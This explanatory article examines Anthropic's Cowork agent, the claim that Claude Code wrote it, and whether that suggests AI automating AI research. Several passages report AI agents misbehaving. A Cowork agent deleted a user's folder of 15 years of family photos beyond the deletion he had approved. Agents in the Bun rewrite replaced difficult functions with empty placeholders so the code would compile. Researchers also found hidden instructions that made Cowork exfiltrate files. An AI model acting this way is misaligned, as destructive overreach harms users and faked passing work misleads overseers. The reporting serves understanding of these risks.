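# Anthropic's Cowork agent and the claim that Claude Code built it

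## What Cowork is and what Anthropic said about building it

Claude Cowork is an AI agent for office work, which the American AI company Anthropic released on 12 January 2026. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Cowork sorts, edits and creates files on a user's own computer. It grew out of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands. Around the release, Anthropic staff said that they had built Cowork in about a week and a half and that Claude Code had written nearly all of the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeated the claim the following week at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

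The claim drew interest beyond the product because Anthropic's main business is developing AI. If an AI system can build Anthropic's apps, could it also take over building its own successor? That would be AI R&D automation, in which AI systems develop better AI, including choosing ideas, running experiments and judging results. One measure of its effect is the R&D speed-up, or how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. Building a desktop app for office work is quite different from automating AI research or speeding it up.

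### From Claude Code to Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 for programmers, who ran it in a terminal, the text window where a user types commands. Claude Code's model acts on the computer through a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step.

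Nothing in that arrangement limits it to programming. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described Claude Code as a general agent disguised as a developer tool. He thought it needed an interface without the terminal and a name that would not scare away non-developers.

By late 2025 many people were using Claude Code for tasks other than programming. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and heads its team, listed some of these uses on X when Cowork launched, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files*. They included planning holidays, cancelling subscriptions, recovering wedding photos from a hard drive and controlling an oven. Beatrice Nolan's Fortune article *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (2026) describes users with no programming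 background who had filed taxes and monitored tomato plants with it. Felix Rieseberg, the member of Anthropic's technical staff whose team built Cowork, dated the growth in such uses to December in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*. He said some of the new users were uncomfortable in a terminal but still used one to manage expenses and organise their notes.

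In its launch post, *Cowork* (2026), Anthropic said it made Cowork because of this demand. The company called the product a research preview, an early public release that the maker says is unfinished. At first only Max subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month, could use it, and only on a Mac. Cherny described it as "early and raw".

### One task, step by step

Willison tried Cowork on launch day by asking it which of the unfinished blog posts in his large drafts folder he could publish soon.

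Willison opened the Cowork tab in Claude's desktop app and attached the folder. Cowork can read, edit and create files in folders that the user attaches, and Anthropic says it cannot access any others. He then asked it in ordinary English to find drafts from the last three months, search his website to check that he had not already published them, and suggest which were closest to ready.

The model, Claude Opus 4.5, replied that it would start with the drafts folder. It then wrote a command to list every text, Markdown and web-page file changed in the past 90 days, which Cowork ran, finding 46 files. Willison noticed that the folder's path in this command began with "/sessions", which suggested to him that Cowork had made the folder visible inside an isolated environment that could not access the rest of his disk.

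The model then looked at the drafts to learn their titles and topics, and ran 44 searches of Willison's site. A side panel checked off the steps and listed the files in use. The model recommended three drafts, ranking a long piece about common arguments over language models first. Willison thought the answer was good except for the third draft, a software upgrade guide that had already appeared in the software's documentation and that he had never meant for the blog. The searches covered only the blog, so they could not have found the published guide.

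Then, for fun, he asked for an animated page to encourage him to finish. The model wrote one as a new file, and the app displayed it beside the conversation.

Cowork differs from a chatbot mostly in how long it works without help. In *Vibe Check* (2026), reviewers at the newsletter company Every reported tasks that ran for half an hour, an hour or sometimes longer without anyone telling Claude to continue. Users could send more messages while it worked.

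### The parts of the system

Willison judged the difference between Cowork and Claude Code to be "not a lot". Rieseberg's account of the design supports this. He told Latent Space that his team never considered rebuilding Claude Code. They started from the idea that the new product should be Claude Code and added things on top.

Cowork's outer layer is the Claude desktop app, which Anthropic builds with Electron, a framework for writing desktop programs with web technology. Rieseberg is one of Electron's core maintainers. At launch, the app ran the Claude Code harness in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one that limits what a program running in it can reach. Willison had Claude Code take the app apart, and it found that the app used Apple's virtualization software to start a custom version of Linux. The model ran on Anthropic's servers, so each step of a task required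 a decision from the cloud before it could be carried out on the user's machine.

Safety was one reason for the virtual machine, and Rieseberg gave usefulness as another. An agent often needs to install software to finish a job, and a cautious system would ask the user's permission each time. Unlike a programmer, a lawyer or marketer probably can't judge such a request, and approving it without understanding it doesn't protect anyone. Inside the virtual machine, Claude could install almost any software, with strict controls on incoming and outgoing network traffic.

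Most of the remaining differences from Claude Code were in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Cowork's system prompt encouraged the model to plan and ask clarifying questions. Office tasks tend to be longer and vaguer than coding tasks, and Rieseberg did not want the model to work for hours and produce the wrong thing. His team also tested Cowork on different material, such as finance or legal work.

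Cowork could also work beyond the chosen folder by connecting to Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. This let the agent act on websites where the user had already logged in, including Gmail, as Every noted.

Anthropic warned in the launch post that Claude could delete files if instructed to and might misread an instruction, although Claude would ask before any significant action. Nolan reported on 24 January that Anthropic had recently added protection against deletion, after a user accidentally removed files.

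The company also warned of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other content that the agent will read. Anthropic mentioned "sophisticated defenses" in the post without describing them, though Cherny had separately named one, summarising web content. Willison doubted that any filter could guarantee safety. He also thought it was unfair to ask people who do not program to monitor Claude for suspicious actions, as Anthropic advised.

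### What the builders said

The claim that Claude Code built Cowork came from Anthropic staff, on X and in a livestream that Every hosted around the time of the release. Anthropic did not mention in its launch post how it had built Cowork.

"We sprinted at this for the last week and a half," Rieseberg said on the livestream, according to Business News Orange County's *Anthropic says its buzzy new Claude Cowork tool was mostly built* (2026), a repost of a Business Insider article. He later qualified the figure because the team had earlier prototypes to draw on. On X he wrote "@claudeai wrote Cowork". He said the humans met in person to make the main architecture and product decisions, and each developer managed "anywhere between 3 to 8 Claude instances" (separate copies of the agent working at the same time) that added features, fixed bugs or looked into possible solutions.

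Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* also quotes Rieseberg as saying that the team spent "more time making product and architecture decisions than writing individual lines of code". Read literally, this means people may have written a few lines themselves.

Rieseberg gave a more concrete example in the podcast. Early in the work on Cowork, he went through Anthropic's internal crash reports, picked out bugs that looked fixable and told Claude to fix them one at a time. He soon had Cowork pick the bugs too. It read the list, separated the fixable bugs from operating system faults, wrote a prompt for each fixable one and started a Claude Code session to fix it. Rieseberg could go to his next meeting while this ran. Cowork was therefore helping to fix its own bugs before it was finished, using a routine that a human engineer had designed.

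Reports differ on what Cherny said about Cowork's code share, the fraction of its code that an AI wrote. Axios quoted him as saying that Claude Code had built "all" of Cowork. Business Insider has "pretty much all", and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* also has "pretty much". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, paraphrased him more loosely on 13 January as saying that the team had "largely" used Claude Code. "Pretty much all" is the safer reading. None of these reports includes a line count or other measurement, so the claim rests on the word of Cherny, who heads the team that makes Claude Code.

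Amodei used the example at Davos on 20 January, in an interview with John Micklethwait, the editor-in-chief of Bloomberg. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) covered his remarks on chip exports. According to a summary of the conversation, Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026), he said that Anthropic built Cowork in roughly a week and a half, almost entirely with Claude Code. The summary is decent evidence of what Amodei meant, but it paraphrases him and calls the product "Coachwork", so it is poor evidence of his exact words. In the summary, Amodei uses the example to support his view that AI ability is growing exponentially, just after the remark that the lead of Claude Code had not written a line of code in two months.

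Amodei told The Wall Street Journal, also at Davos, that Cowork "was built in a week and a half almost entirely with Claude Opus", according to a transcript that the blogger Ernest Chiang posted in *Read With Me*. Opus is the model and Claude Code is the agent that runs on it, so Amodei was presumably describing the same work as Cherny. His "almost entirely" is also closer to Cherny's "pretty much all" than to Cherny's "all".

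When the Journal's interviewer asked whether businesses and governments were doing enough to prepare for AI's impact, Amodei said no. He expected fast economic growth together with high unemployment, and he used programming to show how that could happen. Some engineering leads at Anthropic had told him that they no longer wrote code and only edited what Opus produced. He then mentioned Cowork. He said that engineers would still have a job if only a tenth of the work were left to them, but that this would not last.

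Amodei suggested that software might become "cheap maybe essentially free", to the point where people could spend a few cents to make an app for a single meeting. He also suggested that careers built over decades might disappear. He used Cowork in this passage to illustrate cheap software and threatened jobs, not to prove that AI can improve itself, though he has argued elsewhere that AI is speeding up its own development.

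### Cowork since January

Anthropic opened Cowork to the $20-a-month Pro plan on 16 January and to business customers a week later, and released a Windows version on 10 February. Stan (2026), in *Claude Cowork comes to web and mobile*, reported that a version for the web and phones followed on 7 July, first for Max subscribers. Coding made up only 8.7% of sessions, according to usage data Anthropic published around then. On 16 September, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chatbot on the Pro and Max plans, as it announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*. In the new version, the virtual machine runs in the cloud, and the desktop app fetches a file from the user's computer when the agent needs one. Willison (2026), in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, recorded the explanation for the move in October: users disliked how much disk space and battery the virtual machine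 used, and disliked that closing a laptop stopped the work.

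## How far the building claim holds up

Anthropic's launch statements allow two readings. The strong reading is that an AI wrote a commercial product in ten days. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Claude Code Coded Claude Cowork* says nearly the same, that one AI tool had coded another, ready to ship. There is a good case for this reading. Anthropic released Cowork to customers who were paying at least $100 a month, and its makers say they typed hardly any of the code. People also kept using it. Cherny said in a podcast interview, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026), that Cowork's early growth was much steeper than Claude Code's had been.

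The modest reading is that experts quickly assembled parts they already had, with AI help. At launch, Cowork was mostly Claude Code in a friendlier interface, inside Anthropic's existing desktop app. The engineer in charge had first worked on the technology behind such apps more than ten years earlier. A team like that might have finished in a month or two without any AI.

Both readings rest on much the same facts. The choice between them depends on when one considers the work to have started and what one counts as building.

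### When the clock started

Ten days is a fair figure for the sprint. Rieseberg described it on the MAD Podcast, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic Just Changed Software Again*. Over the December holidays, he had seen tutorials teaching non-programmers how to find the terminal. Then Cherny told him to ship something, probably by Friday, and Rieseberg bargained for Monday to have the weekend. His team met ten days before the release to decide what to release and what it should do.

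The figure therefore covers the time from that meeting to the launch and excludes everything Anthropic had tried before. Rieseberg said in the same interview that it would be "inaccurate" to say he came to the project cold. He told Latent Space that the earlier work was "an important qualifier" to the ten-day number. Anthropic had been making prototypes for "easily a year and a half", all meant to move people from asking Claude questions to giving it tasks. He said Cowork came from picking the right pieces out of those prototypes.

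One of those prototypes looked a lot like Cowork. A colleague whom Rieseberg called Barry had built it inside the desktop app for people who did not want to write code. The team tried it on data analysis and wanted to connect it to the company's data. They found that a text file explaining where the data was and how to request it was enough, so they did not need a special tool. That discovery became Skills, the written instructions that Claude can load for a particular kind of task, and Cowork launched with a set of them.

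Cherny described a shorter period of preparation. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that the team had been "hacking around" for a couple of months to find the right product for non-engineers. At some point someone suggested taking Claude Code and adding guardrails, and building that took about ten days.

These accounts are compatible. Anthropic made prototypes for a year and a half, a small team looked for a product for a couple of months, and the team then built Cowork in ten days. Nobody has said how much prototype code went into the product. Rieseberg compared the situation to building a website with React, a ready-made library for web interfaces, which suggests that the team reused code as well as lessons.

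Rieseberg was open about this at launch, The Decoder reported, but other people mostly left out the qualifiers when they repeated the story. When Amodei told The Wall Street Journal about Cowork at Davos, he said it was built in a week and a half and didn't mention the prototypes.

### Who typed and who decided

Weeks after the launch, Cherny was still saying that Claude Code had typed the code. But making a product also requires someone to choose what to make, how to structure it and when to release it.

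People did all of that for Cowork. Users supplied the idea, in a sense, by using Claude Code for their taxes and tomato plants. Cherny pushed for a release, and Rieseberg's team decided what it would be. Rieseberg told Latent Space that the decision with the most impact was how much the team valued the user's own computer over the cloud. His reasons had little to do with code. For example, a bank may lock the account of a customer who logs in from a data centre, and he doubted that most people wanted a company to copy their whole computer. Anthropic partly reversed that decision in September, when it moved the virtual machine to the cloud.

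Claude Code did change how people made such decisions. Rieseberg said that a product manager used to interview customers and write a specification before anyone built anything. People at Anthropic now tended to skip the memo, build all the candidates quickly and pick the best. When two technologies looked promising, he would now build both versions and try them on a small group. Besides speeding up the coding, this let the team compare working programs instead of arguing about descriptions, though people still made the final choice.

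They were also unusually well placed to pick it. Rieseberg began working on Electron, the framework under Claude's desktop app, at Microsoft ten or twelve years ago, and later helped ship Slack's desktop app. He also put Windows 95 inside an Electron app. Cowork similarly runs a Linux system inside one, so he had already dealt with a version of its central design problem. Cherny said some others working on Cowork were early Electron people too. An engineer with that background can probably tell within minutes that an agent has taken a wrong approach, while a beginner might spend days on it. No one has tested how long a less experienced team would have needed with the same agents.

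It is unclear whether anyone read the code Claude wrote for Cowork before the launch. Cherny described Anthropic's general practice in February, in the Lenny's Podcast episode *Head of Claude Code*. According to an edited transcript from Versolexis, he said that Claude reviewed every pull request (a proposed change to the code) and that a person then reviewed it. He made an exception for prototype code that would never run anywhere. If the Cowork team followed this practice, people checked the code before customers ran it. By May, the show notes of an interview in Lenny's Newsletter listed "why Felix never reads the code Claude writes" as a topic, but that was four months after the launch and doesn't settle what he did in January.

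Another Anthropic project, the plugins feature, fits the strong reading better. Cherny told The Pragmatic Engineer that a colleague named Daisy told a group of agents to build it and left them running for a weekend. The agents wrote the specification, split the work into about a hundred tasks on a project board, and carried them out. The result was "pretty much" the version that Anthropic shipped. A person still chose the feature, but the agents did much of the planning. Neither Cherny nor Rieseberg has described Cowork's development that way.

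### What the team had to build

Gergely Orosz, who hosts the Pragmatic Engineer podcast, asked Cherny whether Cowork was a thin wrapper of perhaps a few hundred lines or complex software. Cherny did not give a line count. He said the product side was quite simple, since Cowork is a tab in an existing app and could inherit much of its logic. He said a lot of the complexity was in safety, because the users would not be technical.

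The table sorts the parts by what Cherny and Rieseberg have said about them.

| Part | What the team inherited | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.5 | Instructions suited to office work |
| Harness | Claude Code | Very little |
| Interface | Claude's desktop app | The Cowork tab and its task display |
| Isolation | Apple's virtualization software and Linux | Code to run a virtual machine inside the app |
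| Permissions | Claude Code's permission system | A redesign for people who are not programmers |
| Browser control | The Claude in Chrome extension | Code to fit its permissions to Cowork's |
| Protection from mistakes and attacks | Some of Claude Code's defences | Guards against deletion, and classifiers (models that screen for danger) |

Cowork inherited most of what makes it useful, including the model and the harness. Without those two, the rest of the app could not carry out tasks. Rieseberg told Latent Space that AI had reduced the work of fitting such parts together in a way that made sense to users.

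The added column is still more than a visual change. The Decoder guessed that the ten days went mainly into the front end, the part of the program that users see. Cherny's list also includes a virtual machine and safety systems that run on Anthropic's servers. But he gave that list a few weeks after launch, and the team was making fixes every day, so some of it may be newer than the sprint, as at least one guard against deletion certainly is.

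On Lenny's Podcast, Cherny said of the virtual machine that "Claude Code wrote all of that code," which is the most specific evidence for the strong reading. Such code is harder to write than interface code, and a mistake in it could let the agent reach files it should not. But Apple's software does the simulating, as Willison found, and the operating system inside is a version of Linux. Cherny was presumably talking about the code that sets up the machine, starts it and controls what goes in and out. Writing that code is serious programming, but a much smaller job than writing a virtual machine from scratch.

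The share of Cowork's code that Claude Code wrote also depends on the age of the inherited parts. Cherny said that Claude Code wrote perhaps 20% of his own code in February 2025, 30% in May, and 100% only in November. If his colleagues' figures followed a similar path, people typed much of the older software on which Cowork runs. "Pretty much all" can then be true of the code the team added in January but quite wrong for the whole program on a customer's computer.

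Those figures also weaken any argument based on speed alone. Cherny told Platformer that he built Claude Code, one colleague built MCP (a standard for connecting models to outside tools), another built Skills and two more built the desktop app. He joined Anthropic in September 2024 and released Claude Code five months later, when he was still writing about four-fifths of his code without it. Very small teams at Anthropic were therefore producing important software before Claude wrote most of the code. Cowork took ten days rather than five months, but its team already had Claude Code to start from.

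### Rough edges and lost files

Nobody at Anthropic called the first version of Cowork finished. Cherny told Orosz that the company always launches "a little bit before it's ready" so that it can learn from users.

The early complaints were mostly small. Dan Shipper, chief executive of Every, told Axios that he could work in only one folder at a time and that the interface was a little confusing. Willison could not work out how to close a side panel that squeezed his animated page into a thin column. The reporter Rocket Drew got less out of the tool, writing in *I Built a Word-a-Day App With Anthropic's Cowork* that it had potential for people who put in the effort and that his own small app "took a lot of work".

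Lost files were a more serious problem. After the accidental deletion in January, Anthropic added a protection that Cherny, speaking to Nolan, called "quite innovative", but it did not prevent the next case. In early February the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and let it delete temporary Office files. By his account, it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. NDTV reported that the agent had removed more than 15,000 photos with a terminal command, which bypasses the Trash. Ordinary recovery tools failed, but Apple's support staff helped him restore the photos from iCloud. The AI Incident Database's *Nick Davidov* page dates the incident to 7 February and treats it as an allegation. Because Davidov had approved a different deletion, a safeguard that only asks for permission would not have been enough.

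Two days after Cowork launched, Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that security researchers had found that hidden instructions could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker.

Human teams also ship confusing panels and security holes, so these defects aren't necessarily the result of AI-written code. Davidov's photos may have been lost because the model misjudged a folder while the program around it worked as designed. The defects are a better reason to question whether Cowork was fully "built" in ten days. By then Anthropic had a product that people would pay for and many liked, but it was still discovering what the product had to prevent.

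### What outsiders can check

Every account of how Cowork came about is from someone who works at Anthropic. Cherny, Rieseberg and Amodei all gain from the story, since it advertises Claude Code. But Cherny and Rieseberg volunteered the prototypes and the inherited software, which make the story less impressive, and their versions agree on the main points. That makes deliberate invention unlikely, but it doesn't measure how much of the building Claude Code did.

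Cowork appears to have no public line count, outside audit or commit history, which would record the author and date of each saved change to the code. Outsiders can take the finished app apart, as Willison did, to learn what it contains, but not who wrote each part or when.

Anthropic has been much more open about another fast project. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude Code to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and that the job took 11 days. He thought three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

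Sumner spent three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig into Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. When it worked, he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The full translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents worked through in batches.

He had to step in when the process went wrong. Early on, the agents disrupted one another's work by running commands that set aside or discarded changes. Later, when he told them to get the code to compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty placeholders. He usually responded by changing the agents' instructions and letting them make the repairs.

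Outsiders can check much of this. The code is public, so anyone can count the lines. Sumner's hourly chart of commits peaks at 695, a rate no person typing by hand could reach. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's public history, counted 276 merge commits, which join one line of work to another. That matches the difference between Sumner's figures of 6,778 commits in total and 6,502 without merges.

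They can also check whether the result works. Bun already had a large set of automated tests written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. Sumner said he skipped or deleted none of the 60,624 tests on one Linux system. He listed 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke after it, and described several in detail. He put the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. Anthropic has published no comparable test results, defect list or cost figure for Cowork.

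Some of Sumner's account still depends on trust. He works at Anthropic, and the year of human labour is his own estimate. A commit log also can't show how much thought he put into the instructions.

The Bun rewrite also can't serve as evidence for the claim about Cowork. Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5, a later and stronger model than the one available in January. His task was also much better defined, because the new program had to do what the old one did. Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, judged that a project like this needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests and a willingness to spend heavily on AI. Cowork had the engineer and probably the budget, but it had no earlier version to match, so no test could establish whether an office worker would understand the product or trust it with a folder.

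Anthropic could clear up part of the question without releasing Cowork's code. It could replace "pretty much all" with a number by publishing a count of the lines added during the sprint, showing how many were new and how many reused, and how many Claude wrote and how many a person wrote.

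## The argument from Cowork to AI that builds AI

The day after Anthropic released Cowork, Alberto Romero of The Algorithmic Bridge presented it as an early sign of recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes better AI, which makes better AI still. He granted that Cowork might not be improving that way yet, but wrote that "the loop, however modest, is closed". The idea dates back to at least 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion", as *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

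The argument has four steps:

1. AI writes most of the code at a company that develops AI.
2. Faster coding speeds up the company's research.
3. Faster research produces better models sooner.
4. Those models write more of the code, and the cycle repeats.

Cowork is evidence that AI can write most of the code for a product. The rest of the argument needs other support.

### Amodei's version

Amodei made the argument at Davos on 20 January (Digital Watch, *The Day After AGI*, 2026). He was on stage with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. The moderator asked whether Amodei still expected a model to match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027. He said the forecast would probably not be far off, according to a machine-made transcript from the World Economic Forum.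 He expected companies to build models good at coding and AI research, then use them to produce the next generation faster.

Amodei's evidence was the Anthropic engineers who had stopped writing code. He thought models might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work from start to finish. Fortune (2026) reported a firmer forecast from Davos, that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. Amodei did not mention Cowork in the session with Hassabis, though he used it that week to illustrate cheap software.

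He also conceded that AI cannot speed up some parts of the loop, including chips, chip manufacturing and model training time. Given these limits, he could easily imagine the process taking a few years, but he found it hard to see how it could take longer.

Six days later Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on AI's dangers that put the argument more strongly. Because AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, he wrote, it was already "substantially accelerating" work on the next generation of models. He thought the company might be only one or two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the next autonomously. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, judged the essay a must-read more for its remedies than its warnings.

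In a footnote to the same essay, however, Amodei wrote that writing all the code and doing a software engineer's whole job are "very different things", because engineers also test software, manage computing and improve products over time. The Cowork team is a good example, since its members still had plenty to do.

Dean Ball took a similar view to Amodei's in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February. He wrote that the leading American labs had begun automating large fractions of their research and engineering. He expected each lab's workforce, counting AI agents, to grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

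### Hassabis's reply

Hassabis agreed that AI was already helping with coding and some research. He thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate because people can check the output. Checking a prediction in chemistry can take longer because a chemist may have to make the compound and test it.

He also thought that AI could not yet come up with new questions or theories, which he considered harder than solving existing problems and called the highest level of scientific creativity. He expected AI to manage this eventually, perhaps after one or two missing ingredients were found. He did not know whether the loop could close without a human, and thought that closing it in some fields might take AGI itself. He kept to his earlier estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade.

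AI research falls somewhere between his two cases. An experiment runs on a computer and returns a score, so researchers can check it sooner than a new drug. But the score may mislead them. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that a model can score better without becoming more useful to people. He accepts that agents can improve a single number, such as a model's error on text it has not seen. But he thinks the best researchers make many ideas work together, which no single number measures.

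Lambert has seen a similar promise fail. During his PhD, from 2017 to 2022, AutoML, a set of techniques for automatically finding better model designs and settings, generated great excitement but never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace top AI researchers any time soon.

### An app around a model

A simpler objection is that Cowork is an application around a model, and building it did not improve the model. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, two months before the app. A model becomes more capable mainly through training, which adjusts the numbers inside it, and the Cowork team did not train a model. Cowork let Claude help people who disliked terminals, but it did not make Claude better at programming. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Coworks*, called the product a rebrand of Claude Code and also repeated the claim that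 Claude Code had written all of it.

This matters for whether the loop is "closed". Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, found that people use "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. Some apply it to any feedback in which a model's abilities help produce better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. Cowork doesn't meet even the loosest of these definitions, since the project didn't produce a better model.

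Toner and her co-authors divide AI research and development by the two main jobs at AI companies. Research engineers write the code for experiments, fix bugs, keep runs from crashing and build the simulated environments in which models train. Research scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power. Building Cowork was product engineering, a separate kind of work that turns an existing model into something people can use.

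The best reason to take Cowork seriously as evidence is that product engineering and research engineering require many of the same skills. An agent that can write a desktop app can probably write much of the code for an experiment too. Toner and colleagues describe an employee of a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to make about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made alone. His company could use them to train future models, so his work belongs to the feedback loop in a way that Cowork does not.

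Romero cautioned that Cowork was "a home game", because the engineers knew the tools and Claude was working on software close to its own. This is a good reason to doubt that a bank or a hospital could build a product as quickly, but a weaker reason to doubt AI's usefulness in AI research, where Anthropic's engineers would also be working with code and models they know well.

Cowork could also help indirectly by earning money for computing power. Amodei said at Davos that more computing power makes models more capable, which brings in more revenue. But revenue from any popular product can pay for chips, whether people or AI wrote its code.

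### The arithmetic of faster coding

Suppose, for illustration, that a research project takes 100 days, 30 of them spent coding. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, those 30 days become 3 and the project takes 73 days, which makes it about 1.37 times as fast overall (100/73). Even if coding took no time, the other 70 days would remain, and the project would be only about 1.43 times as fast.

The general formula is:

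speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the fraction of the original time spent on the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. In the example, p = 0.3 and s = 10. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law.

Suppose AI also takes over running the experiments, so that p rises to 0.6 while s stays at 10. The project then takes 46 days, a speed-up of about 2.17. Extending AI to more kinds of work helps far more here than making the coding instant.

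The 2.17 figure may be too high, though. An agent can start an experiment at three in the morning and restart it after a crash, which saves the hours the experiment would have spent waiting for a person. But monitoring a two-week training run doesn't shorten it. The lab needs more chips or a more efficient method for that.

The formula does not include the share of code that AI writes. If engineers spent as long instructing the AI and checking its work as they once spent typing, the project would go no faster even if AI wrote all the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports a milder form of this problem. As the company produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck.

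In February, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. In the illustrative project, where coding takes 30% of the time, coding would have to become about twice as fast to produce that gain. AI could also have produced it by making some work ten times faster, but that work would have to be less than a fifth of the total.

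A gain of 15 or 20% is valuable to a company in a close race, but it is modest compared with "substantially accelerating", which Amodei had written only weeks before, and with engineers having stopped writing code altogether. It is also a rough guess. In June he put the gain at 20 to 30%, up from 10 to 15% a year earlier, according to a summary of a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). That earlier range is hard to reconcile with the 5% he had given for the summer of 2025, though he described the gain as rising in both interviews.

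Patel asked why, if these tools helped so much, the company with the best coding model had not pulled away from its rivals. In his view, the leading labs were overtaking one another every few months. Amodei answered that a 5% gain had been too small to notice, but that the advantage was now snowballing. He added that some competitors were using Anthropic's models internally. If so, one lab's coding tools could speed up the whole industry without giving that lab a lasting lead.

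### When code becomes cheap

The best objection to the arithmetic above is that the formula compares two ways of doing the same project, but a lab that can write code quickly may choose different projects. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas and time to code three. With agents, she can code all ten, test them on small models and save the expensive training run for the best. If she would otherwise have dropped that idea, the days saved on coding understate her gain. The Cowork team did something similar when it built rival versions of a feature and compared them.

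Anthropic says its staff now use Claude for work that would not otherwise have happened, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the service through which other software uses Claude, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to it, so those four years should not be counted as time saved. The fixes made the API more reliable, which is useful but is not AI research.

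Making code easier to write doesn't remove the need for computing power, either. A researcher with ten ideas still has to run ten tests, and her colleagues now have more experiments to run as well. Someone must also think of things worth trying. Lambert thinks a researcher gains a lot by directing three or four agents, but that only some people could make good use of 30 or 40, and few could come up with 300 tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar solutions, so the hundredth agent adds less than the tenth.

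Favaro and Clark accept that choosing problems and judging results were still human strengths when they wrote, but they argue that automating everything else still matters. Ideas as big as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the sort of work Claude does well. They argue that even if Claude never learns good judgement, each person can direct far more work than before, and the gains will compound.

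Lambert agrees that AI is automating engineering today and will automate basic model research. But he thinks better engineering will give labs a fixed increase in how fast they can run experiments, after which progress will meet new obstacles. Favaro and Clark expect each improvement to help bring about the next.

### Whether the loop feeds itself

A single speed-up, even a large one, does not settle that disagreement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Progress amplifies itself if the feedback is stronger, but a lab where it is weaker may still advance very fast because its researchers were productive to begin with. A lab could also enter the self-amplifying stage before anyone notices an acceleration. Building an app in ten days is compatible with all of these cases.

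In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) uses elasticities to describe the strength of the loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose, for simplicity, that a 10% better model makes research 5% faster, and that this makes the next model 4% better. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4. In the next round, the 4% improvement leads to one of 1.6%, and the effect soon fades. If the product were above 1, each improvement would be larger than the last.

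Cunningham and his co-authors did a rough calculation with existing data and concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. They also say AI might get better at AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work.

Toner and colleagues describe a workshop where experts disagreed about whether progress would speed up or level off. Their forecasts rested on different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same new data could fail to change either side's view. In their note for METR, Cunningham and one of his co-authors listed shortages of data, computing power and experiments as reasons an acceleration might not last, but found none strong enough to rule out a long and rapid one. They were least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

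## What has been measured since about AI speeding up AI research

### The model behind Cowork

Anthropic launched Cowork on Claude Opus 4.5, a model it had released in November 2025. In the model's system card, a document about its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic concluded that the model could not take over the whole job of a junior researcher. Two months before Opus 4.5's release, none of the seven researchers who had tried out Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought that model could do so either.

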